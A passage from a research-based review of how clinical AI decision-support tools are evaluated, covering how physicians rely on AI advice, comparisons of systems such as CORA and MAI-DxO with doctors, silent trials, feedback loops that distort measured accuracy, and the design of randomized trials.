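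These figures don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a wrong answer that already seemed plausible could have led them both to see support in the passage and to switch. To test whether the citations had an effect, an experiment would have to vary their quality separately from the correctness of the answer. Still, the result raises doubts about the FDA's criterion that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. These physicians had the basis on the screen and had to assess it before they could go on, and in 15 of 23 cases they still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that seemed to have support. Training may not fix the problem either. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made doctors less accurate even though they had taken a course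 in AI literacy.

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of not using good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real requests that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients. The current version of the paper includes a randomized crossover study from April 2026, in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six of the cases. Each physician worked on two cases without AI, two with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

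Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A plan scored well if most of its actions were appropriate and it left out few of the appropriate ones. Errors that could cause severe harm counted 24 times as much as mild ones. An automated grader scored the plans, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

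Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But some never opened the chat, and those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. The transcripts show that physicians read many appropriate recommendations and then left them out of their plans. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own answers, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did in the same conversations.

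That last result shows that the physicians and the AI missed different things, but it isn't evidence of good judgement about which advice to take, because the calculation includes all of it, good and bad. Merging works for treatment plans because two lists can be combined and most severe errors on this test were omissions. When the doctor and the AI diagnose different diseases, their answers can't be merged, so somebody has to choose between them.

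### How the pair compares with the AI alone

The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions in the dermatology study, or 87.5%. Physicians were right in 82.6% after reading its answers. They corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but replaced 67 of its correct answers with wrong ones. In six of those 67, the physician had initially agreed with CORA's correct answer and then switched to a wrong one, which the formula assumes never happens. The formula's other simplifications were more accurate. As it assumes, none of the 44 decisions in which both started out wrong ended up right, although independent errors would have produced only about 27 such decisions. The formula predicts an accuracy of 84%, fairly close to the actual 82.6%.

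The version of CORA in the study was not particularly strong. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital could install on its own computers. With GPT-5, the same system scored 93% on the larger set of questions from which the study drew its sample. But that set included only the questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original collection, so CORA could be less accurate on whatever a doctor might ask.

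Wu and colleagues also found that physicians with AI scored below many AI systems working alone. Some of that gap may reflect what physicians wrote down rather than their judgement. The grading was strict, so an action that a plan implied but did not state often counted as an omission. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may assume without writing down but a language model tends to list. The AI systems were also not safe to follow blindly. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases.

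Other researchers have compared AI directly with doctors who don't use it. The most prominent recent comparison tested MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft presented in October 2026 in a paper in *Science* and an announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A second AI model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only the information requested. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper generates one that fits the case, because answering "not available" had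 hinted that the test was irrelevant. A third model grades the diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

MAI-DxO uses one language model to simulate a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to tests that cost too much for what they reveal, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In 2025 the system reached 80% accuracy, or 85.5% when the researchers ignored cost, while a group of experienced physicians averaged 20%.

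In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the complex cases. Generalist physicians who could look things up were right in 36%, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. On more ordinary cases from an emergency department database, the system scored 80%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). IT之家 reports that this was 1.7 times the physicians' accuracy, which implies that the physicians scored about 47%.

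The complex cases exaggerate the difference between AI and actual hospital care, because hospitals would normally send such puzzling patients to a specialist or a team of specialists, and the study tested neither. This objection applies less to another comparison from 2026, described in Smithsonian Magazine, which used the real records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. The AI gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67% of the cases, compared with 50% and 55% for two physicians. The comparison did not affect anyone's care.

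No doctor worked with MAI-DxO in these tests, so the tests measure *a* and *h* but not *r* or *s*. The next table uses *r* and *s* from the dermatology study instead. This is only illustrative, since doctors might treat advice on a baffling case quite differently from advice on a multiple-choice question. The last column gives the adoption rate clinicians would need to match the AI alone, even if they resisted all wrong advice.

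| Cases | Clinician alone | AI alone | Pair | Adoption rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 90% | 84% (calculated) | 74% |
| Dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% (measured) | 72% |
| MAI-DxO, complex cases | 36% | 83% | 68% (calculated) | 88% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 71% (calculated) | 78% |

In every row, the clinician does much better with the AI's help, but the AI alone does better than the pair. Doctors who adopt about 64% of the correct advice they need are below the required rate in each case.

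A second opinion from an AI model can also improve on the first. Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another's treatment plans and found that models from different companies caught more than a model reviewing its own work. The gains depended on a strong model having the final say, and a badly chosen order of models could make the plan worse. In the formula, too, decisions can get worse when the less accurate party has the final say.

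All of these results come from written or simulated cases whose correct answers were already settled. They are good evidence against the claim that a clinician's final say improves accuracy on such cases. Most arguments for leaving the decision to a human are based on the ways a clinic differs from these cases.

### Arguments for leaving the decision to a human

#### Information that is not in the record

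The AI can use only what somebody has typed or told it. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, give the example of a woman who tells a symptom checker that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds while she was lifting a suitcase, which suggests bleeding around the brain. The software doesn't ask about this and sends her for routine follow-up. A doctor told so little should become more worried and ask more questions.

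They cite an experiment with 1,298 members of the public. Three language models identified the condition in 94.9% of written scenarios, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the same scenarios to them in their own words. When researchers cut the information in 1,000 simulated headache consultations to 20% of the full history, the share of cases in which models recognized that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The models in the first experiment, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. MAI-DxO has to ask for everything beyond the opening summary. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Microsoft's Dominic King says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). But MAI-DxO's gatekeeper replies in precise clinical language from a file that doctors wrote, while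 real patients may forget symptoms or be too embarrassed to mention them.

This is a strong argument for having a clinician in the room, but a weaker one for giving her the last word, because she could examine the patient, enter her findings and let the software decide. Sivanathan and colleagues criticize AI that triages patients by itself, not tools for clinicians. The argument for letting the clinician decide is strongest when she knows something she can't easily put into the record, such as that a patient looks much sicker than one would expect from the numbers. She is then more likely to be right when the AI is wrong, and has better grounds for resisting it.

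#### The patient's wishes

Accuracy scores assume there is one right answer, but treatment decisions often have more than one. Wu and colleagues describe a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug and wanted to stay on it. One AI model recommended continuing with extra precautions, partly because of her wishes. A second model's plan was to cancel the next dose, call in her oncologist, and try to build up her tolerance only where intensive care was available. The specialists rated the second plan higher. Although her wish to continue did not make the first plan safe, the next decision still depends partly on what she wants, including how much risk she will accept for a chance of staying on the drug.

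Someone has to explain that choice and find out what she wants. According to a comment quoted in Angelo's (2026) report on a Harvard study of AI diagnosis, many patients "want humans to guide them through life or death decisions". This supports human involvement in choosing a treatment more than it supports a doctor's right to overrule the AI's diagnosis and, read literally, it leaves the final say to the patient.

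#### Accountability

A patient harmed by a doctor's decision can ask the doctor to explain it, complain to a licensing board or sue. If software decides alone, it may be unclear who is responsible. Wu and colleagues observe that developers currently avoid this problem by expecting physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it.

Giving the clinician the final say settles who is responsible, but it improves the decision only if the clinician has a real chance to catch the AI's mistakes. They argue that doctors cannot keep checking every case as AI recommendations multiply, and that health systems will move towards auditing samples instead. A doctor who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day would take the blame for errors she had no time to catch. The law could also put responsibility on the developer or the hospital, so accountability alone does not require a clinician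 to decide each case.

#### Errors outside the test set

Researchers often leave the most dangerous or confusing patients out of a test. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system, which left out patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the cases in which it was sufficiently confident and 87.0% of the rest. In a trial of AMIE, a conversational system that took the histories of 100 urgent care patients, clinic staff first screened out anyone who needed emergency care. Small changes to a case can also affect results, as every model that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when they added details that should have made no difference.

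Average accuracy also treats all errors alike, though missing a bleed in the brain is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A clinician who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if the errors she catches are more serious than the ones she introduces. In the dermatology study, physicians corrected 31 decisions and spoiled 67, so their final say would have been worthwhile if a corrected decision prevented, on average, a little over twice as much harm as a spoiled one caused. Chanda and colleagues did not grade the errors by severity, so nobody knows whether the corrections prevented that much harm.

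Of the four arguments, this one is the strongest reason for caution about replacing clinicians, because a test cannot measure performance on patients it excludes. But it depends on clinicians noticing the unusual failures, and they often don't. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in Kenyan clinics in which clinicians fully or partly followed 59% of the AI's harmful recommendations. If a system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, a compromise would be to let it decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the others to a clinician. It would then be important to check the high-confidence cases, since the headache patient would have been one of them.

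### DECIDE-AI's belief in 2022

The guideline's scope rests on a forecast that AI would "augment rather than replace human intelligence". That forecast was about how medicine would use AI, and is not evidence that clinicians with AI outperform AI alone. IDx-DR, the autonomous eye screening system, was already an exception when the forecast was made, and Utah's pilot is also moving toward autonomy.

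The evidence from written cases supports half of what people often take the belief to mean. AI improved clinicians' performance by nearly 12 percentage points in the dermatology study, but clinicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone on the same questions. A hospital that leaves the final decision to its doctors therefore needs other reasons for doing so, such as the patients the tests left out, and it should find out whether its own doctors catch the errors that matter.

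The guideline's main practical demand, that researchers study how clinicians use the AI's advice, is better supported than the forecast. This study is necessary as long as clinicians make the decisions, and CORA's 87.5% would have been a poor prediction of what its users achieved. Vasey and colleagues acknowledged that users' trust in the AI affects how much influence a system has, but they left trust out of the checklist because there was no accepted way to measure it. The two reliance rates measure what clinicians do when they disagree with the AI, which is closely related to trust. To calculate these rates, researchers need to know the right answer and what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. They can get both from a written test but often have neither in a clinic. The rates may also change as clinicians gain experience with a tool.

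## What changes when recommendations reach patients

Once an AI's recommendations reach patients, researchers can find out whether the tool helps, but they can no longer measure its accuracy simply by comparing its predictions with outcomes. A doctor who acts on the advice may change the patient's outcome, which researchers often use to judge whether the advice was right. Written tests avoid this problem because the right answer stays the same whatever the doctor decides.

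### What makes an evaluation live

In DECIDE-AI's glossary, Vasey and colleagues define live evaluation as evaluation under actual clinical conditions, in which decisions "have a direct impact on patient care". Taken literally, this would include the silent trials it is meant to exclude, because doctors in a silent trial still make decisions that affect their patients. DECIDE-AI's condition that the *supported* decisions affect patient care is clearer. A practical test is whether the output could have reached anyone who was making decisions about the patient at the time.

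By this test, a study is live even if only one doctor sees the advice. Asking clinicians to ignore an alert on their screens does not make a study silent, because the alert can still influence them. If researchers running a silent trial phone the ward whenever the AI flags something dangerous, the trial becomes live for those patients.

A silent trial can be both "prospective" and "real-world", although people often use these words as if they meant "live". A study is prospective if researchers plan it before collecting data on patients as they arrive, and data are real-world if they come from ordinary care. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, count their team's earlier test of EAGLE as a silent trial, although the title of the paper reporting it begins "Real-world deployment". EAGLE is an AI model that examines ordinary microscope slides of lung tumours for signs of a mutation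 in the EGFR gene.

A retrospective study can also examine a tool in live use. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) looked back at hospital patients whose doctors and nurses had already been using an AI alert.

### How a silent trial works

Campanella and colleagues built STEP, software for running silent trials in pathology, and installed it at three institutions to test EAGLE. A trial of this kind goes roughly as follows:

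1. Researchers freeze the model, so that its version stays the same throughout.
2. At set intervals, the software searches the hospital's records for eligible cases.
3. It collects the inputs that exist at that moment and runs the model on them.
4. It stores the output, the time and any errors where the treating clinicians can't see them.
5. When the true result becomes known, the researchers attach it to the stored prediction and compare the two.

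A test on stored data would not reveal many of the faults that turn up in this process. The search may miss eligible patients, a slide may be unavailable, the computer may fail partway through, or the answer may arrive too late to use. An input that appears in every old record, such as a diagnosis code that staff enter at discharge, may not have existed when the doctor had to decide. By counting these failures, researchers learn how often the tool would have given usable advice. They can also count how many alerts it would have produced each day, before anyone has to respond to them.

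*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a children's hospital in Toronto found a fault of this kind. The model was for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor urine drainage. Some of these children need surgery, but many recover without it after years of repeated scans and sometimes painful tests. The model used two ultrasound images to predict which kidneys would need surgery.

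On stored images, the model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.90. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients while the clinical team treated them as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

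The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and running both through the same processing steps did not remove the difference. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on the old and new images together and tested it silently on another 711 kidneys, where its AUC was 0.91.

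Testing on more of the original images could not have exposed this problem, because they were in the format the model had learned from. In the second silent trial, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. At these rates, it would have flagged about 365 of the 711 kidneys, and only about one in five of those needed surgery. That many false alarms might be acceptable if a flag led to another ultrasound, but less so if it led to an invasive test.

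Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups. It caught every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six. A silent trial at one hospital may need to run for a long time to rule out a serious weakness in a small group.

A silent trial can measure the AI's accuracy on local patients, which is *a* in the formula for a clinician and an AI working together. If the researchers record what clinicians decided without the AI, they can also estimate the clinicians' accuracy, *h*, and see whether the clinicians and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. They can't measure *r* or *s*, the rates at which clinicians accept correct advice and resist wrong advice, because clinicians don't see the AI's advice in a silent trial.

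Researchers can ask people about a tool during a silent trial. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families, discussed the tool with the clinical team and found that it took less than a minute to produce a prediction. But clinicians who like the idea of a tool may still ignore it on a busy day, or follow it when they shouldn't. Vasey and colleagues concluded that even thorough testing of human factors before a tool goes live would not reliably find every problem.

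### What silent trials have measured so far

In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. They found 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria. The studies differed widely in their names for this kind of test, their reasons for running it and what they reported. Most reported measures of technical performance, such as AUC or the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the AI's outputs against the clinical truth at the site where the tool was running, and those that did varied in thoroughness. The studies also included relatively little about how people would interact with the tool.

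In a silent trial, it is hard to check whether the AI is right because it may flag a patient whom no doctor thought to test. Without a further test or a careful review of the records, researchers may mistake a case that everyone missed for a false alarm. They may also have to wait months or years for the outcome they care about. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests using an earlier outcome that tends to go along with it. This makes the trial quicker, but the result is less reliable if the two outcomes are only weakly linked.

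The shortage of research on users is partly unavoidable because the treating clinicians can't see the output. Researchers could still show stored outputs to clinicians who are not treating those patients and study how they interpret the outputs.

Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful". Others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. The review is part of Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which is trying to write them.

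CANAIRI argues for silent trials on the grounds that an AI tool can work in one hospital and fail in another, and that each hospital can discover this at low risk. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that hospitals can use the silent period to choose alert thresholds, check data security, look for unfair differences between groups and involve patients. According to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, the project prefers the term "translational trial" for this wider exercise and would include human factors, law, economics and environmental effects.

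Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and co-wrote the Toronto kidney study, wants silent trials to be mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool. The kidney study supports her position, because without a silent trial, a live trial might have begun with a model that flagged every child. But a requirement would achieve little without agreement on what to measure, since a hospital could meet it by reporting one AUC. It would also be expensive if every hospital had to build its own connections to its records. STEP reduces the work by reusing the parts common to all sites, though each hospital must still build and check its own data links. Campanella and colleagues acknowledge that the software does not establish whether a model is safe or effective.

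### How treatment changes apparent accuracy

Suppose an AI tool predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The tool flags 80 of these, along with 120 patients who would have been fine. In a silent trial, its sensitivity (the share of actual cases it catches) is 80%, and 40% of its 200 alerts are correct.

Now the hospital turns the alerts on. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations. The AI has flagged the same people as before, but only 60 patients deteriorate, 40 of whom it flagged. The 40 patients whom doctors treated successfully now count as false alarms, so the AI's apparent sensitivity falls to 67% and the share of its alerts that seem right falls to 20%.

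If the silent sensitivity is *S* and treatment prevents a share *p* of the events among flagged patients, the apparent live sensitivity is:

*S*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *Sp*)

The share of alerts that appear correct falls by the same proportion *p*. If treatment prevented every event among flagged patients, both figures would be zero, and the alarm would appear useless even though it had helped as much as possible.

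Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a model can become a "victim of its own success". Their example is a model that warns of low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, the blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Clinicians may then lose trust in it, or the hospital may withdraw it.

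The live figures can't show which explanation is true. An alarm that prevented nothing would produce the same numbers if only 60 patients in the hospital were ever going to deteriorate and it caught 40 of them with 200 alerts. Accuracy can also drop for ordinary reasons. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) points out that every model has an implicit expiry date, because patients, treatments and methods of measurement change.

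The opposite can happen when a prediction leads doctors to give less care. Suppose a model flags 100 intensive care patients as beyond help, but only 60 of them would die if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw care from all 100, and all of them die. All the flags now look correct, although acting on them caused 40 deaths. Suppose also that the model did not flag another 900 patients, and 40 of them die.

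| | Alarm, silent | Alarm, live | "Beyond help" model, silent | "Beyond help" model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events among flagged patients | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Events among other patients | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 60% | 71% |
| Share of flags that look right | 40% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
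| All events | 100 | 60 | 100 | 140 |

Every measure of accuracy worsens for the helpful tool and improves for the harmful one. Only the bottom row correctly shows which tool helps, and a hospital that has switched a tool on for everyone has data for only one column of each pair.

### Harmful predictions that come true

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. They give a hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy among people with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best prospects. The model learns, correctly, that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The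 hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who would not. Patients with fast-growing tumours die even sooner than before, and the model separates the two groups better than ever.

Their proof covers a simple setting. There is one treatment, one outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they follow the model strictly, so care changes for only one of the two groups. If the AUC rises, the gap between the groups has widened. Whether this is good news depends on which group's care has changed:

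| Change in treatment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor outlook lose a treatment that everyone used to get | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook get a treatment that nobody used to get | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients get a treatment that nobody used to get | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Low-risk patients lose a treatment that everyone used to get | Beneficial | Harmful |

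The "beyond help" model belongs in the first row and the alarm in the third. In simulations that did not assume unusually strong treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. A model that was highly accurate on old data could still be harmful, because their conditions for harm do not depend on that accuracy.

The table is less useful for monitoring a real tool, because doctors rarely treated everyone or no one before the tool was introduced, and they don't follow its advice strictly. The team recommends using the table only to look for past harm from a model that a hospital introduced without proper testing.

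They also proved that, in the same simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the event. If the model stays calibrated, treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. In the alarm example, flagged patients had a 40% risk in the silent trial and a 20% risk once doctors could respond. If the risk had stayed at 40%, the alarm would not have prevented any events.

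A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for treatment decisions, although van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude otherwise. Their proof concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. If a model that predicts survival leads doctors to stop giving radiotherapy to patients who would live just as long without it, its predictions stay calibrated and those patients avoid the side effects.

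Retraining a model on data from live use can make matters worse. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model trained on old records predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the predicted chance falls to zero. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses it on these patients.

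Retraining a model after it has helped patients also makes it less accurate, because it learns that patients who look very ill often recover but not that treatment is the reason. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* describes a simulation of this problem. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. Models can also interfere with each other. A new mortality model lost 8 to 15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model that predicted kidney injury.

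### Clinicians' actions in the data

Silent trials avoid these loops, but they don't measure what would happen without treatment. Doctors in a silent trial notice and treat many sick patients without seeing the AI's warnings. If a patient recovers as a result, the AI's warning counts as a false alarm, even if the patient had been in danger.

Doctors' actions can also make an AI look better than it is. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test for lactate. If the AI uses that order as an input, it can predict sepsis partly by detecting the doctor's suspicion. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, describe this problem in an early sepsis model from Epic, a US company that makes medical record software. The model's AUC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse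 than guessing, on those also made before the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment.

This comparison is imperfect because leaving out the later predictions also changes the mix of patients. Not every model depends so heavily on what doctors do. For an updated version of the Epic model, the AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when researchers left out predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

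During a silent trial, an alert that comes an hour after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can still count as a correct prediction, but in live use it would mostly repeat what she already suspects. Researchers can check for this by comparing the time of each stored alert with the first recorded sign of a clinician's concern. The clinician may have been concerned earlier, since doctors don't write down every suspicion.

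Once an AI system is live, its advice can influence the tests and diagnoses that researchers use to judge it. An alert may prompt a blood test, and ordering it may raise the patient's next risk score. More testing can also uncover cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. This was a reasonable measure in a silent trial, since the surgeons had not seen the prediction. In live use, a high score might help persuade a surgeon to operate, and the score would then be counted as correct because the child had surgery.

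### Measuring a tool after it goes live

One solution is to keep the AI running silently for some patients after it goes live for others. Researchers randomly assign groups of clinicians or wards to see the alerts or not, run the same version of the model in both arms, and store every output. AI Consult's shadow mode could be used for this.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 patients like those in the alarm example, and 100 deteriorate in the silent arm and 60 in the other. Researchers can measure the tool's accuracy in the silent arm and its benefit by comparing the two arms, a difference of 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. Without stored outputs from the silent arm, they could still measure the benefit, but they would not know which of the 100 patients the AI would have flagged.

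The comparison should also include patients without alerts. In the example, 20 of these 800 patients deteriorate in each arm. If 35 deteriorated in the live arm, alerts might be drawing staff attention away from them, as could happen with a sepsis alarm. Researchers should classify each patient by whether they had any alert and analyse flagged patients from the first one, because treatment after an alert can change later scores in the live arm but not in the silent one. Even the first alert may not be fully comparable if the tool has already changed how closely staff monitor everyone.

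A silent control arm still measures the model's accuracy in patients receiving usual care, rather than in untreated patients. Care in that arm can also become less like usual care if clinicians learn from the tool on one ward and then work on a control ward. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend trials that randomize groups of clinicians or wards, though neither paper discusses running the model silently in the control arm. Balcarcel et al. add that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

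When a hospital has already turned a tool on for everyone, researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of responding to its alerts by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. This method is called regression discontinuity. The two groups are probably much alike, but staff respond only to the higher scores, so if outcomes jump at the threshold, the response is the likely cause. In the 2024 study of deterioration alerts, staff responded to scores above 65. The researchers found fewer escalations of care among patients just above that threshold, but no statistically significant reduction in deaths in hospital.

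The researchers measured the combined effect of the score, the alert and a joint discussion between doctors and nurses, so their result can't show how much the score contributed. It also applies only to patients near the threshold, and the estimate became less certain when they included patients further from it. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a tool is easier, but other changes in care over the same period can produce the same difference.

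Whatever the study design, researchers need to record what clinicians did after each alert. If clinicians usually gave the recommended treatment and the predicted events became less common, the model's accuracy may have fallen because the treatment prevented those events. If clinicians ignored most of the alerts, prevention is unlikely to explain the fall, and the model itself may have got worse.

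A more ambitious solution is to change what the model predicts. Most models estimate a patient's risk under whatever care patients received in the past. A model for "prediction under intervention" estimates the risk with and without a particular treatment. In the radiotherapy example, it could have shown that patients with fast-growing tumours had the most to gain, despite their poor outlook. Ideally, researchers build such a model with data from randomized trials of the treatment. If they use ordinary records, they have to assume they know all the important reasons why some patients got the treatment and others did not, but doctors often have reasons they never write down.

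## What effect a live study measures and how to randomize it

Decision support affects a patient's health only through the decisions a clinician makes after getting its advice. A randomized trial can show whether patients do better when clinicians get the advice, but if the trial finds no benefit, there are several possible explanations. The advice may have been wrong. It may have been right, but clinicians ignored it or got it too late. Or clinicians may have followed it and made better decisions, but those decisions made no difference to patients' health.

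Each explanation calls for a different remedy: a better model, a better way of presenting its advice, or a different medical problem to work on. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out that trials often leave this chain implicit, so readers may conclude that a tool is useless when the problem is how it presents its advice.

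### From advice to outcome

An effect usually shrinks at each step of the chain. Suppose that clinicians working alone make the wrong decision in 300 of 1,000 visits. The AI is right in 200 of these 300, and clinicians adopt its advice in 100 of those 200 while keeping all their own correct decisions. Correct decisions rise from 70% to 80% of visits. If one in ten of the corrected decisions prevents a hospital admission, admissions fall by 10 per 1,000 visits, say from 5% to 4%.

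A simple trial would need about 290 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in decisions at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 6,700 in each arm to detect the change in admissions. This is one reason many trials use a process outcome (what clinicians did) instead of a patient outcome (what happened to the patient). Improving a process outcome helps patients only if better decisions lead to better health.

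AI software helps doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy, but it is uncertain whether this prevents bowel cancer. The software marks possible growths on the camera's video while the doctor examines the bowel and removes adenomas. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, which is a reason to expect the software to prevent cancers. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that many of the extra adenomas are tiny and that no randomized trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths. Doctors who use it also remove about 11–39% more growths that could not have become cancer.

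To find out which step in the chain failed, researchers can record how often clinicians agree with the AI in both arms, which requires running it in the control arm without showing its advice. Suppose agreement is 60% without the advice and 75% with it, and correct decisions rise from 70% to 76%. Out of every 100 decisions, the advice changed about 15 and produced a net gain of 6 correct ones, which is a net gain of 40 per 100 changed decisions. If the decision is yes or no, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, so about 70% of the changes corrected an error and 30% introduced one.

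The trial would have provided little evidence about the quality of the advice if the advice had changed only 1% of decisions. If it had changed 15% with no net gain, clinicians would have followed bad advice as often as good advice.

This calculation, which Wang and Baiocchi adapt from economics, assumes that nobody abandons a decision *because* the AI agrees with it. The assumption may not always hold. In six cases in the CORA study, physicians dropped a correct answer that the AI had also given.

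### Four effects of assistance

Clinicians may treat a tool's thousandth recommendation differently from its first. They may have learned when to trust it, stopped checking it, or begun to ignore it after too many alerts (alert fatigue). "The effect of the tool" is then ambiguous, so researchers have to specify their estimand, the exact quantity the study aims to estimate.

Wang and Baiocchi define four estimands. In a simplified version of their notation, *Y*ₜ(past, now) is the average outcome at time *t*. The first entry is 1 if clinicians had assistance for all their earlier decisions and 0 if they had it for none. The second is 1 if they have assistance for the present decision and 0 if they don't. Suppose the outcome is the share of correct decisions, with these values:

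| | No assistance now | Assistance now |
|---|---|---|
| **No assistance in the past** | *Y*ₜ(0,0) = 70% | *Y*ₜ(0,1) = 80% |
| **Assistance in the past** | *Y*ₜ(1,0) = 66% | *Y*ₜ(1,1) = 76% |

Each of the four effects is a difference between two of these cells:

| Effect | Definition | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | *τ*ₜ = *Y*ₜ(1,1) − *Y*ₜ(0,0) | Always using the tool, compared with never using it | +6 points |
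| Immediate | *δ*ₜ = *Y*ₜ(0,1) − *Y*ₜ(0,0) | Using it for the first time | +10 points |
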